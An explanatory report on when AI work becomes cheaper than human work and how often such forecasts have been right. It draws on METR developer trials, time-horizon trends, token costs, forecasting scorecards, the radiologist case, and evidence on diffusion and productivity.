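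Having another AI check the work would reduce that cost, but when the Center for AI Safety tried this, its automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. A checker had to open the model to see its flaws. An AI critic was more useful before delivery, when it reviewed drafts and sent them back for improvement, though this used more compute.

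GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval and 6.25 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The gap is probably mainly due to the kind of work tested. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require professional design or video software. Neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI can take over. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. High scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work from beginning to end.

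### METR's trials with software developers

The most direct way to estimate *v* is to time people as they work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025, in a trial described by the programmer Simon Willison. The programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task.

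Programmers in METR's study took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent longer. In the break-even condition, this makes *v* about 1.19, counting the time spent writing instructions and waiting as well as checking. The programmers would have lost time even if their tools had been free, but they told METR afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

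METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits 4 percent faster. These speedups correspond to a *v* of roughly 0.82 and 0.96, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed either group by up to 9 percent.

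METR thinks that these figures probably understate the benefit and that its data have become unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

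Timing people is also less reliable when they let AI agents work alone. Some programmers started an agent on one task and did something else while it ran, so it was unclear how many hours the task had taken. In such cases *v* could be very low, but only if the programmer can trust most of what the agent produces.

In early 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more valuable AI made their work, which is different from how much faster it made them. A researcher may use AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken a day, but if the chart wasn't worth a day's work, AI hasn't created a day's worth of value. Clawdbytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026) reports that the typical answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. The same people estimated about 1.3 times for March 2025.

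That last figure is hard to reconcile with the first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down during the same months. The survey covered different people, many of whom may have had tasks that were easier for AI. But the first trial is a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own gains. Programming tools have probably passed break-even for most developers by now, since people who refuse $50 an hour to work without them must value them highly. Nobody has measured well how far past break-even they are.

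### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. The price of tokens from a model of a given quality has fallen quickly, but the rate of decline in the break-even formula should be based on the cost of a whole task. Newer systems use more tokens on each task because they work through problems at length, run programs, check their own drafts and start again. If the price per token falls by 80 percent and the system uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

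The cost ratios that Patwardhan and colleagues report in GDPval imply that GPT-4o used about 7 cents of compute per task and GPT-5 about 76 cents. OpenAI charged no more per token for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, so the elevenfold increase came from GPT-5 using more tokens.

GPT-5's higher success rate saved about $96 of human work per task for 69 cents of extra compute. When human time is most of the cost, spending more on compute to reduce that time can bring break-even closer.

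A better model can also push break-even further away. Fable 5's success rate on the freelance projects was 7.5 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, but its budget was $150 instead of $50. On a typical $200 project, that improvement is worth about $15. If Fable 5 used just $20 of the extra $100 it was allowed, the client would have done better to stay with the older model.

The number of tokens a task needs also varies widely between models of similar ability. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent of 122 professional tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent, but Opus used 21.5 million tokens and Astra used 5.1 million. Opus would cost less than Astra on these tasks only if its price per token were less than a quarter of Astra's.

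Even that comparison may not hold for other kinds of work. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes a test by the company MindStudio in which Astra cost $198 and Fable 5.1 cost $113 on the same twelve coding jobs. Another tester had found Astra cheaper. The cost depended on how the tester phrased the instructions, how long the models were set to think, how much earlier text they could reuse cheaply, and which program ran them.

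A firm that wants to know when AI will become cheaper than human work for its own tasks therefore needs to run a sample of those tasks with AI every few months and record the full cost each time, including the hours its staff spend on review. The compute bill will be easy to collect, but few firms track how long an employee spends reading a draft before deciding to rewrite it.

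## How well the dates have been forecast

To turn a break-even calculation into a date, forecasters have to predict how fast costs will fall or AI will improve. They have done this by extending past trends, modeling the economy and asking people for their judgment. Most of the AI dates they publish are for when AI will reach a certain capability, though readers often take them as dates when jobs will disappear.

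### Extrapolating past costs

The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly steady percentage each year, a pattern that economists call Moore's law after the famous trend in computer chips. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead such trends can be trusted, using data on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

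*y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)*

Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line. The best forecast therefore starts from today's cost and adds the average past change for each year ahead.

To test this, they went back to each year in the records, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Because some technologies are far noisier than others, they divided each error by that technology's noise before pooling the results.

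If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error after *τ* years, with the drift estimated from *m* past changes, is

*K²(τ + τ²/m)*

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows with the square of the horizon because the same mistake repeats every year. When the drift is estimated from five past changes, the typical error grows from 1.1 times *K* after one year to 10 times *K* after 20. The actual errors were larger than this because good and bad years tend to cluster, but the predicted and actual errors matched fairly well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the clustering.

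*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) includes two series, one automotive and one for the industrial chemical phthalic anhydride, in which costs fell at the same average rate, about 7 percent a year. But the yearly noise was 0.047 for the automotive series and 0.152 for the chemical. With 20 years of data, a forecaster would expect either cost to halve in about nine years. By the formula, the typical error at that point equals about two years of progress for the automotive series and seven for the chemical. A backer with 11 years of funding would have roughly a three in four chance of seeing the automotive cost halve in time, but only a three in five chance for the chemical.

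Under Wright's law, the main alternative, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An earlier comparison quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019) found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two usually agree because production also tends to grow steadily. In the automotive series, cumulative production grew by 2.7 percent a year, and each 1 percent of growth went with a 2.8 percent fall in cost. Together these give an annual fall of 7.6 percent (measured in logs), the same as the simple time trend. But if production itself lowers cost, waiting for a cheaper product won't work when everyone else is waiting too.

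Farmer and Lafond's test makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is, because they kept only the 53 of 66 technologies that had clearly improved. Their method still suits break-even dates, because it gives a probability that one technology will be cheaper than another by a given year. They demonstrated it with solar panels. For AI, the two costs would be the accepted-output cost and the cost of human work, but hardly anyone has recorded the accepted-output cost for more than a year or two. A forecast based on two past changes has a typical error of 4.2 times *K* five years out, compared with 2.5 times *K* for one based on twenty.

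### The length of task AI can complete

Forecasters have better records of capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures each model by the length of software task it can complete, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR pays people to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve of the form

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

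where *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length at which it should succeed half the time. The steepness *β* determines how much shorter the horizon is at higher reliability. If *β* is 0.8, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a prediction from that month that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of passing about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for a newer model, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks to measure such a model properly.

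METR added longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, is now about a working week and doubles about every 3.6 months. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was too low, as she suspected in March.

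METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the measured time humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

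The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on today's horizon. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the current pace. A 2.3-fold error in today's horizon moves that date by only four months. If the doubling time went back to seven months, as METR first estimated in 2025, the same progress would take more than three years.

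Some doublings may be harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may similarly level off or rise sharply among the month-long tasks that nobody has tested yet.

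The horizon measures capability and is a weak guide to when deployment breaks even. It leaves out the price of compute and the time people spend checking the output, which can be expensive when a model fails half the time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can usually score. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job, partly because the human testers knew as little about each project as a new employee would.

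*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with AI's performance on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into horizons, which adds error, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. A 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress at the current doubling time, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the benchmark trend.

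Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Much of his data comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million over 250 working days. That may be worth paying to speed up an important experiment, but few employers could afford it.

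Models are particularly weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

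### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, a model of the world economy that Epoch AI released in 2025, links compute, automation and output in a loop. It is meant to show how the date would change if investment doubled or stopped, which a trend line can't do.

In GATE, "effective compute" rises when people spend more on chips, chips get cheaper or algorithms improve. An algorithm that halves the computation needed counts the same as doubling the number of chips. As the largest training run grows, AI can do a greater share of the economy's tasks. The rest of the compute runs AI workers on those tasks, which raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more compute. The model assumes that they look ahead and choose the investment that benefits them most over time.

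The forecast's dates depend heavily on how much effective compute full automation would require, which nobody knows. Raising the requirement a thousandfold delays full automation by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by more than six years if it grows threefold.

Two people can agree on when AI will reach a given capability and still expect very different output a year later, because the effect on output depends on how well plentiful AI work can replace scarce human work. Suppose AI does unlimited work on half of all tasks and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, meaning that the two kinds of work replace each other poorly, output can at most double if people stay on their current tasks, or quadruple if everyone moves to the tasks AI can't do. If the elasticity is one, output has no ceiling.

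GATE is less useful for forecasting when AI will be widely used. In its basic version, AI can start on a task as soon as it is capable and there is enough compute to run it. Optional settings slow down workers' moves between tasks and make investors less certain, but none account for the time people spend checking AI's work. With the default settings, investors immediately put far more money into compute than real investors have. Either real investors are too cautious or the model makes automation look too easy, and we can't tell which from the model alone. Epoch AI offers GATE as a way to explore assumptions, and GATE has no real record of dated forecasts to score.

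### Surveys and scored forecasts

Researchers have also asked experts for dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

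Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. This seems inconsistent with the survey's instructions, which were to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. Both questions also specified that machines had to be cheaper than people, so the answers combine a capability date with a break-even date. The main difference was that one question was about tasks and the other about occupations. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the 69-year gap between the two dates suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind.

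The fairest test is to score forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Todd (2026) did this for 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He covered his own forecasts and those of AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). He also looked at *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

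| What was forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| First solution of a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
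| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The first four rows are about capability. The others are about use, since customers may pay for a system long before it saves them money.

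Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. His own forecasts of test scores were higher than most people's but still far too low. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

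Nearly all the misses in the table happened because the faster trend continued, so they aren't seven separate examples of poor judgment. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasters might have looked too optimistic on most of these rows.

The superforecasters' revenue forecast was too low even after a later correction to OpenAI's figure. In October 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full. The corrected figure is about $50 billion, and adding Anthropic's $65 billion gives $115 billion. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, but if its figure shrank by the same proportion as OpenAI's, the total would still be about $96 billion. The correction may not affect Todd's July total, because the $70 billion figure dates from September. Todd already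 thought his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might be too high, and the correction makes that more likely.

### Why the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has regularly published revisions to its forecasts, which makes them easier to judge than most. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. By August 2026 the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years away would take 27 to 34 months. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the overall pace of progress, though it underestimated revenue.

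Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved a lot. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. In the spring, Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including a faster METR trend. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80 percent horizon he thought such a coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. That cut was his judgment of how capable the coder must be, which could not be derived from a trend.

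By August his median was November 2027. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to October 2070, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. They had started using two other measures: how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI earns.

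In November the group predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Such an AI is one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

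The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4 percent.

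They were right to take a surprise that large seriously, but the evidence is thin. Applying the same 80 percent to METR's range gives a speedup of anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, and 1.2 would have justified a much smaller revision. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the result consistent with other signs of progress and stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This supports the direction of the result but leaves the size of the speedup uncertain.

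Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because several of the methods use data from Anthropic, and an error in that data could shift their dates together.

The November forecast predicts when AI will reach a given capability. Even if it is right, an AI that can do all white-collar work could still be too expensive for many offices, or unavailable because its developer keeps the scarce compute for its own research.

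### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known forecast with too early a date is about radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both deadlines have now passed.

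American hospitals still cannot find enough radiologists. About 37,500 radiologists treated patients in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, in 2023. Training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists that year than in 2016. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton now admits his prediction about the job was wrong.

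He was closer to right about the technology. In a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI support cut the work of reading the images by 44 percent without missing more cancers. But reading images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. If that share were 36 percent, and AI saved 44 percent of reading time on every kind of scan, a hospital would need about 16 percent fewer radiologist hours. A 19 percent rise in the number of scans would cancel the saving.

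Hinton treated the date when AI could do one task as the date when it would be widely used across a whole occupation. Following his advice would have been harmful because training a radiologist takes years. If American programs had stopped taking new trainees after his remark, the country would now lack about five yearly classes, or more than 5,000 radiologists. Students could have decided better by asking how much of the job the task made up and whether cheaper scans would lead doctors to order more of them.

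### Too slow on capability, too fast on jobs?

Most of Todd's evidence suggests that forecasters underestimated what AI can do, though company leaders and *AI 2027* are exceptions. Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Hinton and the companies that promised millions of robotaxi rides overestimated how quickly AI would replace people, but most of the forecasters Todd scored did not. They expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports that there hasn't been one.

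Superforecasters expected AI capabilities to advance much more slowly than they did, but were roughly right about how soon jobs would change. The forecasts that expected jobs to change too soon came mainly from prominent technologists, who understood what the systems might do but knew less about the occupations.

Some of their predictions appear in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August it had settled five of the 12 forecasts it follows, and four had missed. The misses included Hinton's, a forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and one that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its record doesn't represent forecasters in general. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

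Too few forecasts about jobs have been settled to show how often people get them wrong. A forecast of "no large effect yet" is also easy to get right for a while, and it would have been right in every earlier year. The superforecasters' success on employment would mean more if they could also predict when the effect will become large.

Forecasts of break-even dates have had even less testing. Svanberg and colleagues made one of the few dated forecasts, estimating that computer vision would not break even on half of vision tasks until 2026. The true date was probably earlier, since many firms can now use general-purpose models. To find out, someone would have to recalculate the cost of those tasks with today's models, including the time people spend checking the answers.

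## Why wide use lags behind break-even

A forecaster who correctly predicts when a technology will break even can still be wrong about when most firms will use it. Firms first have to replace working equipment, change people's jobs and learn what the new system does well. Economists have estimated how long this took in the past, but people disagree about whether it will take nearly as long with AI.

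### Factories and the electric motor

The best-known case is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still made up less than 5 percent of the capacity that drove machines in American factories. They reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly only in the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's station opened.

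The delay arose largely because factories had been built for steam power. As Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, a large central engine turned belts that drove the machinery. Machines had to stand close to the rotating shafts that carried the power, and a repair to one shaft could stop a whole floor. Many owners who bought an electric motor first used it to turn the same shafts, which saved some energy but left the building and the work unchanged.

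The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could put up light, single-story factories because the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. David calculated that the growth of motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the speedup in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

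Many factory owners were right to wait before replacing steam with electricity. Suppose a steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run, an electric one costs $75,000, and either building costs $40,000 a year to finance. Someone building a new factory should choose electricity, because the total would be $115,000 a year instead of $140,000. An owner who has already paid for a steam factory should keep it, because running it costs $15,000 a year less than financing and running an electric one. David found that electrification went fastest in growing industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery, which were building new factories anyway.

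So part of the 40 years came before break-even for the owners of working steam factories. The price of power also mattered. David says electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when regulated electricity rates fell substantially relative to other prices. Cheaper power is a simpler explanation than Rinehart's, which credits looser rules that let factories experiment.

Electricity was not unusually slow to spread. In a 2010 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lags ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than 20 years for personal computers and the internet.

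An adoption lag in their sense ends when a country starts to use a technology, which may be long before most people there do. For AI, that lag has nearly vanished. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in an international review of AI safety that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, though the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The 45-year average is therefore a poor forecast for AI. How much people will use AI after they start is harder to predict.

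### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a firm takes working time but produces little that statisticians count. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modeled this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a major new technology also invest in training, new procedures and redesigned products. National accounts leave out most of that investment, so productivity growth at first looks lower than it is. Later the investment raises output, but statisticians don't count it among the firm's inputs, so growth looks higher than it is. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

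Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and 10 of them spend one year redesigning the firm around AI. Sales fall to $9 million for the same hours of work, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the new procedures are worth the $1 million of lost sales, the firm has produced as much as before. The next year everyone returns to ordinary work and the firm sells $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by 20 percent, although the firm sells only 8 percent more than it did at the start.

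Brynjolfsson and his coauthors applied the method to computer hardware and software. They estimated that by the end of 2017 American productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. That number depends on how much firms had invested in things nobody measured. They inferred this amount partly from stock prices, so the 15.9 percent figure would be too high if investors had overvalued those firms.

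A disappointed investor can also use the J-curve as an excuse. A firm that adopts a useless system will see the same early dip in productivity as one that adopts a good system, and their results will differ only later, when the good investment pays off. A manager who uses the J-curve to explain poor results should therefore say when the reorganization will end and how much output per hour should have risen by then.

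### How much work people do with AI

A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) cites a comparison of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent. The surveys measured different things. Someone who has tried a chatbot may never use it at work, and a firm that uses AI to write advertisements may do everything else as before.

The United States Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. The share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The share then jumped because the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. On this broader question, it rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

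The bureau has since changed the question again because of an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

Other sources give much higher figures, mostly because they cover different firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with two of them. The consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people about their organizations, and 36 percent worked for ones with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which handles business spending, counts how many of its customers pay for AI in a given month, but those customers may not resemble other businesses. Ramp's index also misses free tools and AI built into other software,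 as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

| What is counted | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey respondents whose organization regularly uses AI somewhere | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |
| Businesses in Ramp's sample that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| American businesses with 250 or more employees that used AI | 41% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
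| All American businesses with employees that used AI | 25% | Late October 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, from Todd's scorecard | 5.7% | End of 2025 |

Even the firms that use AI mostly use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57 percent of firms using AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions in the survey. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it.

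Many firms have no plans to use AI. In Canada, 52.7 percent of businesses had none, according to Friesen (2026) in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*, though the share with plans had more than doubled since 2024.

David's figure for 1900 was the share of factory power that came from electric motors, not the number of factories that owned one, so the fairest comparison is with AI's share of work. On that basis, AI at the end of 2025 was about where electric motors were in 1900. Motors took 18 years to reach that point after Edison's station opened, while AI took three years after the release of ChatGPT.

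### The productivity evidence in late 2026

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI has begun to raise American productivity slightly. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) wrote in November that the signs are visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large". He separately estimates that spending on data centers has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the stock market boom. Those figures measure extra demand, so they would be much the same if the data centers stood idle.

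In July, Furman divided firms into three groups, according to Feng's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Most barely use AI. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have not yet benefited, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and he expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

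Experts disagree about whether the same statistics show an effect from AI. A Stanford expert argues in Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, that the United States has already entered the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, began to see signs of AI in the national figures after a large upward revision in early 2026. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Ilian Mihov, an economist Feng also interviewed, calculated that productivity had fallen in 2026 after allowing for the equipment that workers use.

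A rough calculation suggests why economy-wide productivity figures can't settle whether AI is raising productivity. Suppose AI helps with 6 percent of all work and cuts the time for that work by a quarter. The economy then saves 1.5 percent of its working time. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year. A data revision or a change in the mix of industries could easily hide an effect that small or be mistaken for it. Firms' own reports are consistent with an effect of this size or smaller. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

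Cost savings may also be the wrong measure of what firms gain from AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that American executives attributed their gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to cutting costs. A firm that uses AI to make something it would never have paid a person to make has no earlier cost to compare it with, so the break-even calculation doesn't cover it. They also found that measured gains lagged behind the ones executives perceived, which is a reason to be cautious about the executives' explanations.

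### Is "diffusion" an excuse?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the main argument for slow diffusion in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the changes people make to use the products. They expect those changes to take decades. Where mistakes can hurt people, institutions demand evidence and regulators enforce limits. Developers also have to learn from real use which errors matter, which they can't do quickly if each error is dangerous. Driverless cars fit this account well.

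The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks such arguments often hide a weakness in the AI. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the head of Anthropic that "diffusion is cope". He argued that employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring a person is slow and risky. An AI worker should be easier to take on, because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they learn, and an employer who has tested one copy can order more. If firms still prefer people, it is probably because people do the job better.

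Patel built AI tools to find the best clips in a transcript, a task that involves only text, and rated the results seven out of ten. He still hired people, because he could teach a person his tastes over several months and had no comparable way to teach the AI.

Dario Amodei replied that diffusion is real, and fast but not infinitely fast. A programmer can start using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, straight away. A large company first has to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews, and its leaders have to persuade the managers below them and plan the rollout to thousands of developers. Individual programmers and start-ups therefore adopt new products many months before large companies do. He thought that revenue in the trillions would follow AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, or conceivably five. He found it hard to imagine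 that the industry would not earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030.

Amodei's main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together now have annualized revenue of roughly $115 billion. To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, the industry's revenue would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year from that base. That is slower than Anthropic's past growth, but no industry has kept up such a pace at that size. Amodei also has an obvious interest in the forecast. His figures don't contradict the Census Bureau's, because revenue can grow quickly while most firms hardly use AI, if the firms that do use it spend heavily.

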